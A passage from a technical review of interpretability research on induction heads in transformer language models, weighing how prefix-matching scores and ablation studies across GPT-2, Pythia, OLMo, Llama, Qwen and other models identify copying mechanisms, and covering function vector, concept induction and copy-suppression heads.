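This helps to rule out one mundane explanation for a high score. When a string of 50 tokens appears twice, the target is always 49 positions back, so a head that always attended 49 positions back would score perfectly without matching anything. Such a head would have to be very sensitive to distance, and the top scorers are among the least sensitive. (Varying the length of the string would test the same explanation more directly.)

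$\rho$ is less precise for finding induction heads. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30% contains about 307 heads, most of which are not among its strongest induction heads. Bento concludes that a low $\rho$ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. Some of the remaining heads may match content in another way, such as by comparing meanings. Bento can't identify them because the only check on $\rho$ is the prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens, and a head that matches meanings but ignores literal repetition counts as a failed prediction. The same limitation applies to any new measure that researchers validate only against the old one.

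### From presence to universality

Every model family the surveys cover, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, OPT, Llama and Mistral, has heads with prefix-matching scores far above chance, although the number of heads and their layers vary. This strongly supports the weakest universality claim, but only for models trained on text with enough repetition. It is weaker evidence for claims about all transformers, or about how models learn from context in general.

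The surveyed models are not independent samples. Nearly all are decoder-only transformers trained to predict the next token, many of them on overlapping data. In the Anthropic sweep, each model was trained once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. GPT-Neo and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Finding induction heads in a second model from the same family adds little evidence, so the 40 models in Nanda's mosaic provide much less evidence than 40 unrelated models would.

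Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations from three random starting points each. Within each configuration, the induction heads emerged at nearly the same point in training, so they don't depend on a lucky start. In other experiments, repetition in the training text determined whether the heads formed, which makes the data shared across models look more important. The forty models all learned from long, repetitive text, so we can't tell from them what happens without it.

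Checking only whether a model contains at least one high-scoring head is also a weak test. Suppose each head had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a cut-off by accident, independently of the others. The smallest of Anthropic's six larger models, with 32 heads, would have at least one accidental pass about 3% of the time, and the largest, with 1,600 heads, about 80% of the time. With a lenient cut-off, large models could seem to have induction heads simply because they have more heads.

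This objection does not apply to the highest scores, such as those of up to 0.98 in Llama-3-8B. Under the random-attention model that Aoyama and colleagues used, the chance that a particular position out of 51 gets at least 90% of a head's attention is $0.1^{50}$. A score of 0.9 requires attention weights near that level at most of the positions in the second copy, and this is unlikely to happen by chance in any realistic number of heads. The objection does matter for counts that include low-scoring heads and for claims about how many induction heads a model has.

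Real heads do not attend at random, however, so it would help to have a more realistic comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same method to networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon.) A researcher would compute a model's highest prefix-matching score, then do the same for $n$ randomly initialised copies. If $k$ of the copies match or beat the trained model, the p-value is

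$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{n + 1}$$

If none of 99 copies reached the trained model's score, the p-value would be 0.01. The surveys described here don't report this test, but two come close. The first saved versions of Anthropic's small models had trained for 50 updates, and those of Aoyama and colleagues' models had trained on 250,000 tokens. In both surveys, the heads reached high scores only later.

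Untrained networks are easy to outscore, since their attention is usually close to even. A higher score shows that training produced the pattern, but trained models contain many regular patterns, and induction may be only one of them. To find out, researchers need to compare induction with other attention targets. Xu's comparison with randomly chosen positions sets a chance level but doesn't look for other patterns. *Through the Bottleneck* scored its heads on four patterns, but the three besides induction were attention to the previous token, the first token and nearby tokens, none of which would reveal another way of learning from context.

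Surveys that look for only one attention pattern miss any others, and two experiments show that models can copy without the prefix-matching pattern. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained with a penalty on high prefix-matching scores. At two settings of the penalty, the scores fell but the models still learned to repeat random strings. In the paper's example, the model attends to positions one away from the usual target and gets the information it needs there. Aoyama and colleagues found something similar in models trained on artificial data, in which tokens were unrelated to their neighbours except for frequent repetitions that the researchers had imposed. These models had low prefix-matching scores but predicted repeated tokens well, and some of their heads strongly raised the logit of the correct token. The researchers could not explain this and suggest that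 it may be an alternative mechanism. Both training setups were unusual, so the results don't show that ordinary models copy in these ways, but a survey based on the prefix-matching score would have missed the copying in both experiments.

Searches that do not start with an induction pattern partly answer this objection. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) took the 20 heads in each model that best matched people's brain responses during reading and grouped them by how they attend, which gave 3 to 13 groups per model. Attention to repeated material recurred across models, which suggests that researchers did not find it merely because they were looking for it. Attention to new material also recurred, and a survey of prefix matching would have missed it.

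*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far they depart from a prediction based on averages, using two million tokens of web text. Among the 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B, the head with the highest induction score (0.94) ranked third, and three more induction heads were in the top fifteen. Induction heads also ranked highly in GPT-2. This is good evidence that induction heads stand out even when nobody specifies their pattern in advance. But across all of Gemma's heads, the rank correlation between induction score and departure from the prediction was only 0.45, and most of the top fifteen were other kinds of head. Gemma's strongest induction head ranked 203rd on a second measure, which compares a head's behaviour from one occurrence of a token to the next. This head seems to do little on ordinary text until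 something repeats.

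## Removing high-scoring heads: effects on copying

The surveys found heads with the induction pattern in every model family they covered, but they could not establish that these heads do the copying. Researchers test this by removing the heads and measuring how well the model then repeats text. Copying gets worse in most of the models tested, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Copying also depends on some heads that never show the induction pattern.

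### The first ablations

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing heads from their small models one at a time at many points in training and recording the change in the token-loss difference. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning measured this way, from the time they formed until the end of training.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls ablations by far its strongest evidence, but it has none for its six larger models. For small models with MLP layers, it considers the ablations strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium evidence that the heads account for most of it.

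The evidence for models with MLP layers gets a lower grade because some of their in-context learning can come from an MLP layer processing what a head wrote. Removing the head also disrupts that processing, so the resulting drop in in-context learning doesn't measure the head's own contribution. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from different heads, so removing heads one by one can account for nearly all of it.

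The token-loss difference in these ablations reflects everything a model gains from a longer context, so it does not isolate copying. A direct test of copying needs text in which repetition is the only useful cue.

### Removing heads as a group

Xu ran such a test on larger models, using the same 2,000 texts used to calculate the selectivity ratio. In each text, the model has to predict B after the second A. Xu removed a group of heads at once and compared the result with removing random heads from the same layers.

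An intact GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters predicted B in 16.1% of the texts. Removing six chosen heads reduced this to 0.85%, while removing the random heads reduced it to 10.6%. The drop was therefore 2.8 times as large for the chosen heads as for the random ones (Xu gives the ratio as about 4).

Xu did not choose these six heads by their attention patterns. Instead, Xu collected each head's outputs at the last token of every text into a matrix and calculated how many directions they span. If the matrix has singular values $\sigma_i$, the measure is

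$$\text{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Xu picked six heads by how a measure of their output's variability developed during training. The measure is 1 for a head that always writes in the same direction and higher for a head whose output depends heavily on the text. Three of the six heads had the induction pattern, and the other three were previous-token heads. Removing any one of the induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any one of the previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. This evidence is useful because Xu did not select the heads for the induction pattern.

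In three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu selected induction heads by attention, using a selectivity ratio cut-off of 50. This gave three or four heads per model. Xu also removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads in each model. The table shows how often each model predicted B.

| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
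|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Removing either group nearly eliminates copying, as the two-step circuit predicts.

These results are less reliable than they look because the intact models had low accuracy. OLMo 1B got 20 of the 2,000 texts right when intact, 1 without its induction heads and 44 without the random heads. The intact model is still copying, since its accuracy was 1% and guessing among the 9,900 tokens that Xu drew from would be right about 0.01% of the time. But it had little accuracy to lose, and getting a few more or fewer texts right would change the percentages a lot.

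The controls are also noisy. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused almost three-quarters of the damage that removing the induction heads did. Xu attributes this to other heads in the same layers that also help with induction. An unlucky draw is another possible explanation, because each control figure in the table comes from a single random selection. Xu later drew eight more controls for a larger group, the heads with a ratio of at least 10. None of them reduced OLMoE's accuracy below 3.85%. In Pythia 1B, accuracy with these new controls ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, and the original draw for the larger group had given 36.05%, nine times the accuracy of the intact model. Xu looked for a consistent cause of this jump but found none.

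The previous-token ablations seem to have no control of their own. Xu reports the same control figures for both kinds of head, although the two groups differ in size and come from different layers.

The models all depend on induction heads for this test, but some depend on a single head much more than others. In OLMo 1B, removing two heads reduced accuracy to 0.05%, and removing more made almost no further difference. Pythia 1B's accuracy was 0.25% with three heads removed and 0.05% with six, and it reached zero only with eleven removed. Pythia 410M's accuracy started at 3.7% and fell to 0.85% with three heads removed, 0.10% with eight and zero with eleven.

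### The same task learned six times

Some of this variation could come from chance in training rather than from differences between model families. To study this, Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters six times from different random starting points. The training text consisted of children's stories with an inserted retrieval task. A passage gives a secret code, which is a word from a fixed list of 512, and the model later has to answer a question with that code.

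All six models learned the task, but no two had the same set of heads whose outputs came to depend on the code. In the model Xu labels s42, these were four heads in the first of the eight layers. In the other five models, they were in the last three layers.

| Heads removed | Accuracy of s42 | Accuracy of s271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| The four heads found in s42 (first layer) | 15.1% | 25.1% |
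| The four heads found in s271 (last two layers) | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads from the last two layers | 84.4% | 51.8% |

Removing each model's own high-scoring heads severely damaged its copying. Removing four other first-layer heads from s42 left its accuracy at 84.7%, so the damage in s42 did not come from disturbing the first layer in general.

The table shows that the four first-layer heads found in s42 also matter in s271, and Xu concludes that both models use the same four heads. That would be odd, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and the two models started from different random weights. Xu's control heads for s271 came only from the last two layers, so they do not rule out the possibility that removing any four first-layer heads would have done similar damage.

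The first-layer heads in s42 matter more for universality. When the model has to produce the code, each of these heads gives 14–27% of its attention to the place where the code first appeared, 42 to 95 times as much as it gives to a typical other position. Xu compares this to induction, but a first-layer head cannot use the two-step circuit. It can instead learn to recognise the codes directly, because they come from a fixed list. The models therefore do the same job, but at least one of them probably does it without induction heads, and the prefix-matching score would be unlikely to detect the heads responsible.

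### Single heads in eight small models

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed only the head with the highest prefix-matching score from each of eight small models, then compared the damage on a synthetic copying task with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads. In a separate run, Saldaña Ulloa removed the whole MLP layer alongside the top head. In the table, higher damage means worse copying, and negative damage means copying improved. The last column shows how many standard deviations the top head's damage is above the average for random heads.

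| Model | Highest score | Damage without the head | Damage without the MLP layer | Head against random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.946 | 0.097 | 0.258 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.935 | −0.056 | 0.123 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.964 | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.466 | 0.144 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.413 | 2.158 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.652 | 0.650 | 4.2 |
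| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.094 | −0.270 | 2.1 |

The effect is statistically significant in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each with p = 0.04, the lowest value possible with 24 controls. If the eight tests were independent and the heads had no special role, three or more tests would reach this level only about 0.3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the prefix-matching score predicts poorly which models show the effect. All eight models have a head that scores at least 0.869, against a chance level of about 0.011, yet in the three GPT-2 models removing that head harms copying no more than removing a random one.

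The raw damage can also be misleading without a random baseline. Removing the top head did almost equal damage in DistilGPT2 and Pythia-410M, but only the damage in Pythia-410M was much greater than that from removing random heads. In Pythia-70M, removing the top head did a lot of damage, but so did removing random heads.

Saldaña Ulloa describes the damage from removing the MLP layer as comparable to or larger than that from removing the head. This is true in five of the models. In the three where the head had a significant effect, removing the head did more damage, and Pythia-410M copied better without the MLP layer. An MLP layer is also much larger than a single head, so it is not surprising that removing one often does more damage.

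Removing the head from Pythia-160M left the model's preference for real words over impossible letter strings essentially unchanged, which suggests that the head's role is fairly specific.

### Larger groups in larger models

Predicting the next token in ordinary text often requires matching more than one token. After "San", the next token might be "Antonio" or "Francisco", and both may have appeared earlier. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences like this in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. They arranged eight random tokens in four different orders and showed the model each order eight times in a shuffled series. Each token can then have several successors, so the model has to look further back to predict which one comes next.

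Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences. When Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so either it has some other way to predict part of the sequence or the screen missed some relevant heads. Removing an equal number of random heads had little effect, although the researchers did not match them to the induction heads by layer.

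In these models, the induction heads in earlier layers attend about equally to all the successors of a token. Some in later layers learn, as the sequence goes on, to attend to the successor that fits the current order. Both types pass the usual test because each token has only one successor in a string repeated once.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, published in April 2026, tested recall in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In its main copying task, the prompt contains ten lists of 14 letters. Each of the first nine is followed by a copy, and the model must copy the tenth. The table shows the probability that the model follows a letter with the next one on the list. It includes only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B because the other two models in the study didn't reliably learn the task.

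| Model | Intact | Without 50 induction heads | Without 50 random heads | Without 100 induction heads | Without 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads impairs copying far more than removing 50 random heads in the instruction-tuned models and Qwen's base model, but the difference is smaller in Llama's base model. With 100 heads removed, removing random heads does nearly as much damage as removing induction heads in several cases, and does more in instruction-tuned Qwen. The 100-head results therefore mostly show that a model missing that many heads cannot do the task.

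The same study also used a simpler test. The model reads 500 common words in random order, followed by one of those words again, and the researchers measure the probability it gives to the word that came next in the list. Spreading the probability evenly over the 500 words would give each one 0.2%. Gemma-2-9B's base model gave the correct word 7.1%, which fell to 0.2% when 100 induction heads were removed. But removing 100 random heads also reduced it, to 0.5%. Llama's base model gave the correct word only 0.1%, so the probability could hardly fall further, and removing 100 random heads raised it to 0.9%.

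Removing 100 random heads increased the probability in every model except Gemma's base model. This resembles Xu's result for Pythia 1B, and the study suggests an explanation that could fit both: some heads in an intact model may work against copying, so that removing them strengthens it. (The study also reports results for up to 300 heads, but in the base models the figures for 200 and 300 random heads are identical to five decimal places. The larger removals may not have worked as intended.)

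### Heads that change roles during training

The results so far are from fully trained models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) applied the same screen to checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE saved during training. All three models learned to copy early, but the heads responsible kept changing.

Xu compared the heads that passed the cut-off when the first induction heads formed with those that passed it at the end of training, dividing the number of heads in both groups by the number in either. The ratio was 0.33 for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 for OLMoE. These groups are small, so a few heads change the ratio a lot. In Pythia 1B, two of six heads were in both groups. OLMo 1B kept its one original head, and its ratio is low only because two more heads passed the cut-off later.

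The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had selectivity ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. When the 124-million-parameter model continued training on a different collection of web text, the same five heads passed the cut-off before and after. But that extra training covered only about half a billion tokens, while OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion.

Xu then removed the heads that had lost the pattern to test whether they still contributed to copying. The result depended on what each head did instead.

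Some induction heads became attention sinks, heads that give most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. Three early induction heads in Pythia 1B did this. Removing them soon after they formed reduced copying accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training had no harmful effect. A head in OLMoE also became a sink and stopped mattering for copying.

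Other heads became duplicate-token heads and kept contributing. One of the two strongest early heads in OLMoE had no induction pattern by the end of training, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, from about 5%.

L3H15 in OLMoE (layer 3, head 15, counting from zero) is the clearest example of a head that contributes to copying without being an induction head. It was a duplicate-token head at every point that Xu examined, and its induction ratio never rose above 1, so the induction screen could not have selected it. Removing it reduced copying accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.5 points for random heads in the same layer, a difference of more than five standard deviations.

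Xu explains this by describing duplicate detection as a step in the induction circuit. That explanation is incomplete, because the standard two-step circuit has no duplicate-token head. GPT-2's pointer-arithmetic route has one, but it needs position information in the residual stream, which models built like Llama, including OLMoE, do not add directly. L3H15 might instead signal that a token has occurred before, which later heads could use to decide when to copy. Xu's ablations do not distinguish these possibilities.

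The finding also comes from a single training run of one model, whose baseline accuracy was low. However, Xu compared each result with four to eight random draws, so the evidence for L3H15 is stronger than the evidence from single-draw comparisons for whole groups.

### Checking the ablations

Huang tested whether ablations like these measure what researchers take them to measure. In GPT-2, intervening at the wrong place in the layer gave results that had almost no correlation with those of correct ablations (r = 0.057). In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, and in both models the two methods had no heads in common among their top five. Anyone using a published ablation therefore needs to know where in the layer it took place. Xu zeroes each head's output at the correct place, before the output matrix mixes the heads together.

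The choice of measure can also hide an effect. In Huang's copying test, the input is four words followed by the first three again, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the fourth word 99.5% of the time. When accuracy is this high, removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its top prediction. In an arithmetic test, GPT-2 scored 0.0%, so no ablation could reduce its accuracy.

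Huang measured the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer, which can vary in both situations. On the copying test, the intact model averaged −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered this by 0.41 nats on average, to −1.24 nats, or about 29%. A measure based only on the top prediction could miss much of this change.

These limits apply to other studies too. Xu's billion-parameter models score close to the floor, and scores on the letter-list task start close to the ceiling, so removing a single head had little effect there. The low baselines may be due more to the tests than to the models. In Xu's test and the 500-word test, only one token repeats before the model has to answer. In Huang's test three words repeat, and in the letter-list task the model has already seen nine lists copied.

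In Huang's tests on GPT-2, the five heads whose removal hurts copying most are L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. Three of them are in the first layer, and first-layer heads cannot be induction heads, so this result is also a problem for the standard account. The top five in DistilGPT2 also include three first-layer heads.

These heads might detect duplicates, or they might do general processing that all later layers rely on. In GPT-2, the effect of removing them was not clearly specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, removing them affected copying much more than arithmetic (p = 0.001), which suggests a more specialised role. Huang does not claim that any of these heads perform induction.

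Between them, Huang and Saldaña Ulloa found that removing GPT-2's highest-scoring head caused no loss on a copying test, while the heads whose individual removal did the most damage include several that cannot match prefixes. The tests differ, but redundancy may explain much of the contrast.

### Redundancy

If several heads do similar work, removing one can leave accuracy unchanged because the others remain. Suppose three induction heads each add 2 to the logit of "Lopez", and without them some other word would lead by 3. With all three heads, "Lopez" leads by 3. With one removed, it still leads by 1, so it remains the top prediction.

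Even the loss understates the heads' combined effect when they are removed one at a time. In this example, if those two words are the only candidates, removing one head increases the loss by 0.26 nats, and the three separate increases add up to 0.79 nats. Removing all three heads at once increases the loss by 3.00 nats, about four times that sum, although no head changes its behaviour to compensate for the missing ones.

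Olsson and colleagues also caution that removing a head may not reveal its full importance. A model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its logits. When one head's contribution disappears, this rescaling can amplify the remaining contributions, including those of similar heads.

In s42, the model with the four first-layer retrieval heads, Xu found that removing the heads one at a time lowered copying accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, or 37 in total, while removing all four together lowered it by 69. The 124-million-parameter model shows no sign of such redundancy. Removing each of its three induction heads alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and removing all three along with three previous-token heads lowered it by 15. Pythia 410M has eleven induction heads, but removing one of them alone halves copying accuracy. A small effect from removing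 one head therefore means different things in different models, and researchers can't tell which without also removing groups of heads.

Redundancy can also affect the earlier step of the circuit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Saanum and colleagues removed one previous-token head and observed an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to successors, which suggests that it did not depend on that previous-token head alone. However, it almost completely lost the ability to choose the successor that fitted the current order. Other heads may have supplied the information about the previous token, while the removed head may have carried information from further back.

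Removing more heads at once reduces the problem of redundancy, but it can also stop the model from working regardless of which heads are removed, as the letter-list results with 100 random heads show. A convincing test removes enough heads to overcome redundancy, but few enough that the model still works when the same number of random heads is removed.

Instead of removing heads, Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, slightly shrank one token's input vector and tracked how the change spread through the model. The text was 64 random tokens, repeated once. In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, changing a token in the first copy mainly affected the same token in the second copy. In later layers, the strongest effect moved to the position just before it, where the model has to predict that token. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same shift, though less smoothly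 in Llama. This order is consistent with models first detecting that a token has occurred before and then using the token that followed it, which would give heads like L3H15 a role.

Luick also added up how much each layer contributed to this signal in Gemma-2-2B. Attention and MLP layers contributed about equally, with a sharp rise in the last two layers that came mostly from MLP layers. The method measures how strongly the model responds to a change, not whether a component improves the prediction. But it selects no heads in advance, and the results suggest that even literal copying involves much computation that attention scores can't measure.

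## Mechanisms of in-context learning found by other methods

The answer to a copying test appears in the context, but the answers to many few-shot tasks do not. Researchers have found heads that handle these tasks by using causal experiments, analyses of weights and large samples of ordinary text. Some of these heads have low prefix-matching scores, while others probably have high scores even though they do something other than induction.

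### An answer that is not in the prompt

In the prompt "Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, Japan: Tokyo, Norway:", the correct answer is "Oslo". Suppose each word and punctuation mark is one token.

At the final colon, an induction head attends to the tokens that followed the earlier colons, "Lima", "Nairobi" and "Tokyo", and raises the logits of these three wrong answers. A head that must match more than the colon has nothing to copy, because "Norway" appears only once.

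A head that only copies tokens from the context cannot directly raise the logit of "Oslo", which doesn't appear there. To answer "Oslo", the model has to identify the relation between each country and its city, then apply it to Norway using knowledge from training. The induction head may still help indirectly, since later layers could use its output as a sign that the answer is a capital city.

### Function vector heads

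In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to search for heads that carry the relation between inputs and outputs in a prompt's examples. This method moves a head's output from one prompt to another and measures the effect on the answer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson described a similar idea the same month in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*.

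1. Collect few-shot prompts for a task that the model answers correctly. Average each head's output at the last token over these prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "Peru: Tokyo, Kenya: Lima, Japan: Nairobi, Norway:", so that the pairs no longer show the relation.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the first step. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

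If $a_h(p)$ is the output of head $h$ on prompt $p$, and $P_t$ is the set of good prompts for task $t$, the average is

$$\bar a_h^t = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

The head's causal effect on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with correct answer $y$ is

$$\text{CIE}_h(\tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_h := \bar a_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

For example, if the replacement raises the probability of "Oslo" from 5% to 9%, the effect is 0.04. A head's score is its average effect over many shuffled prompts and tasks. A head that only copies capitals would probably score low, because the good and shuffled prompts contain similar cities for it to copy.

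In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues selected the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448. Most were in the early-middle layers. The sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top ten}} \bar a_h^t$$

Adding this function vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream at one layer raised it to only 9.5%, so the selected heads' outputs represent the task in a more usable form. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries the models could answer when given ten examples.

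The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues prompted GPT-J with "If you ever travel to [country] you have to visit". Adding the country–capital vector raised how often the capital appeared in the next ten tokens from 23.2% to 70.4%. For Italy, it changed the city named from Florence to Rome.

The vector has much less effect in late layers. This suggests that later layers combine the task with the country to find the answer, and that the vector does not directly raise the logit of "Rome".

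At the end of a few-shot prompt, the ten function vector heads attend mainly to the example answers, as an induction head at the final colon would. But Todd and colleagues found that not all ten show the induction pattern on other texts with repeated tokens. A survey of prefix-matching scores would therefore miss some of them, and the scores of any heads it did select would not show that their outputs encode a task.

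### Heads that copy meanings

In translation, the prompt usually contains the answer's meaning but not its spelling. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* finds concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

The search uses words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The test text contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and "w". The researchers record each head's output at the last random token before the second "w". They insert it at the same position in a text where other random tokens replace the first half, including "waxwing". Then they measure the change in the probability of "ax", two tokens after the insertion point.

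A head that copies one token at a time should promote "w" at that point, and only a head that carries more of the word should also promote "ax". Over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and phrases, where $c_2$ is the second token of each, the score is

$$\text{ConceptCopying}_h = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{output of } h \text{ inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{no insertion})\Big]$$

A token copying score uses random tokens instead of words and measures the effect on the first token. Few heads rank near the top on both scores. As a control, the researchers measured whether heads promote the second of several random tokens. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, so the concept heads do not simply copy any list of tokens.

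However, single heads have tiny effects. The best concept head in Llama-2-7B has a score of 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next best scores roughly a tenth of that. Stronger evidence comes from removing many of these heads together.

The ablation prompt lists ten words and then their translations, and the model has to supply the last translation. Other versions ask for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words, exact copies of English words, or exact copies of random tokens. Removing the top concept heads from Llama-2-7B reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. Removing the top token copying heads destroyed the model's ability to copy random tokens but not its ability to translate. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either group of heads is enough. Each ablation impaired tasks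 that the other left intact, so the losses are not just a general effect of removing many heads.

The separation was weaker when the researchers used only single-token words, and Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results when they removed its token copying heads. But in all four models, removing concept heads did much more harm to the tasks that depend on meaning than to the other tasks.

Removing 32 token-copying heads also changed how the models copied whole passages. Llama-2-7B kept the meaning of a sentence but changed some of its wording and word order. Llama-3-8B rewrote a four-line Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The researchers chose 32 because removing more heads stopped the copying altogether.

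The copied meaning does not seem tied to a language. When the researchers moved the concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating the Spanish for "child" into Italian to a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7B wrote "child" in Chinese. Moving the outputs of function vector heads between translation prompts changed the output language but not the meaning. The two roles are not fully separate, since in each Llama model a single head has the highest score for both.

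Concept heads have low to moderate prefix-matching scores, and the leading ones in Llama-2-7B reach only about 0.20. The cut-off of 0.3 that Crosbie and Shutova mention would probably miss them. However, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* weights attention by the size of the value vectors, so the scales differ slightly. The scores may be above zero because some random tokens are complete words, and for a one-token word, the end of the word and the next token are the same position.

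*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes these heads from semantic induction heads, which Ren, Guo and colleagues described in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024). Semantic induction heads encode syntactic and semantic relations. Such a head might attend to "Norway" and raise the logit of "Oslo", even though "Oslo" is not in the prompt. The definition does not require the head to attend to the token after an earlier match, and random tokens rarely have meaningful relations to one another. A semantic induction head could therefore have a low prefix-matching score, though this is inferred from the definition, not measured.

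### Heads that suppress copying

The score can also select heads that suppress copying. After "All's fair in love and", a model that copies too readily might predict "love" again. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that one head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7, mainly prevents such errors. When earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, L10H7 attends to that token and lowers its logit, which here raises the probability of the correct word, "war".

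The researchers studied web text rather than a narrow task. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most, among those it improved, and 80% of the sample fitted this description. The head's weights also fit the description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token's logit one of the ten that fall most.

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything it does except attend to tokens the model already predicts and lower their logits. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{partial}}$, with the change from removing the head's direct output entirely, $D_{\text{full}}$. Both are average KL divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The share explained was

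$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{partial}}}{D_{\text{full}}} = 76.9\%$$

Given its mechanism, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small should have a high prefix-matching score. In "lamp grey seven oak lamp", induction heads predict "grey" at the second "lamp". L10H7 then attends to the earlier "grey", the position whose attention the score measures. McDougall and colleagues instead measured the effect of each head's output, using sequences of repeated random tokens, and found that L10H7 lowered the logit of the repeated token more than any other head in the model.

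Copy suppression probably explains at least some of the heads with negative copying scores that Olsson and colleagues left unexplained. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker forms of copy suppression in Pythia models.

Suppression can also make copying heads look less important in ablations than they are. When McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy names in GPT-2 Small, later heads partly made up for the loss. L10H7 and another suppressing head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of this compensation because they had less copying to suppress. Suppressing heads may also be why some random ablations improved copying.

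### Differences among high-scoring heads

Even heads that copy can use different rules. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, head 1 and head 5. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compared them using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's output into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The features most associated with head 1 responded when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text.

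The researchers then checked this without the autoencoders. On random tokens, head 1's induction score was below 0.3 with a single matching token and rose above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token.

They also took long matches from real text and replaced one of the earlier matching tokens, leaving only a one-token match. Head 1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 still averaged 0.43.

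The usual test does not reveal this difference. In a repeated string of 50 random tokens, 48 of the 49 scored positions have at least two matching tokens, so both heads score well. Xu's selectivity test repeats only one token and would probably give head 5 the higher score. Two surveys could therefore classify head 1 differently even if both measured correctly.

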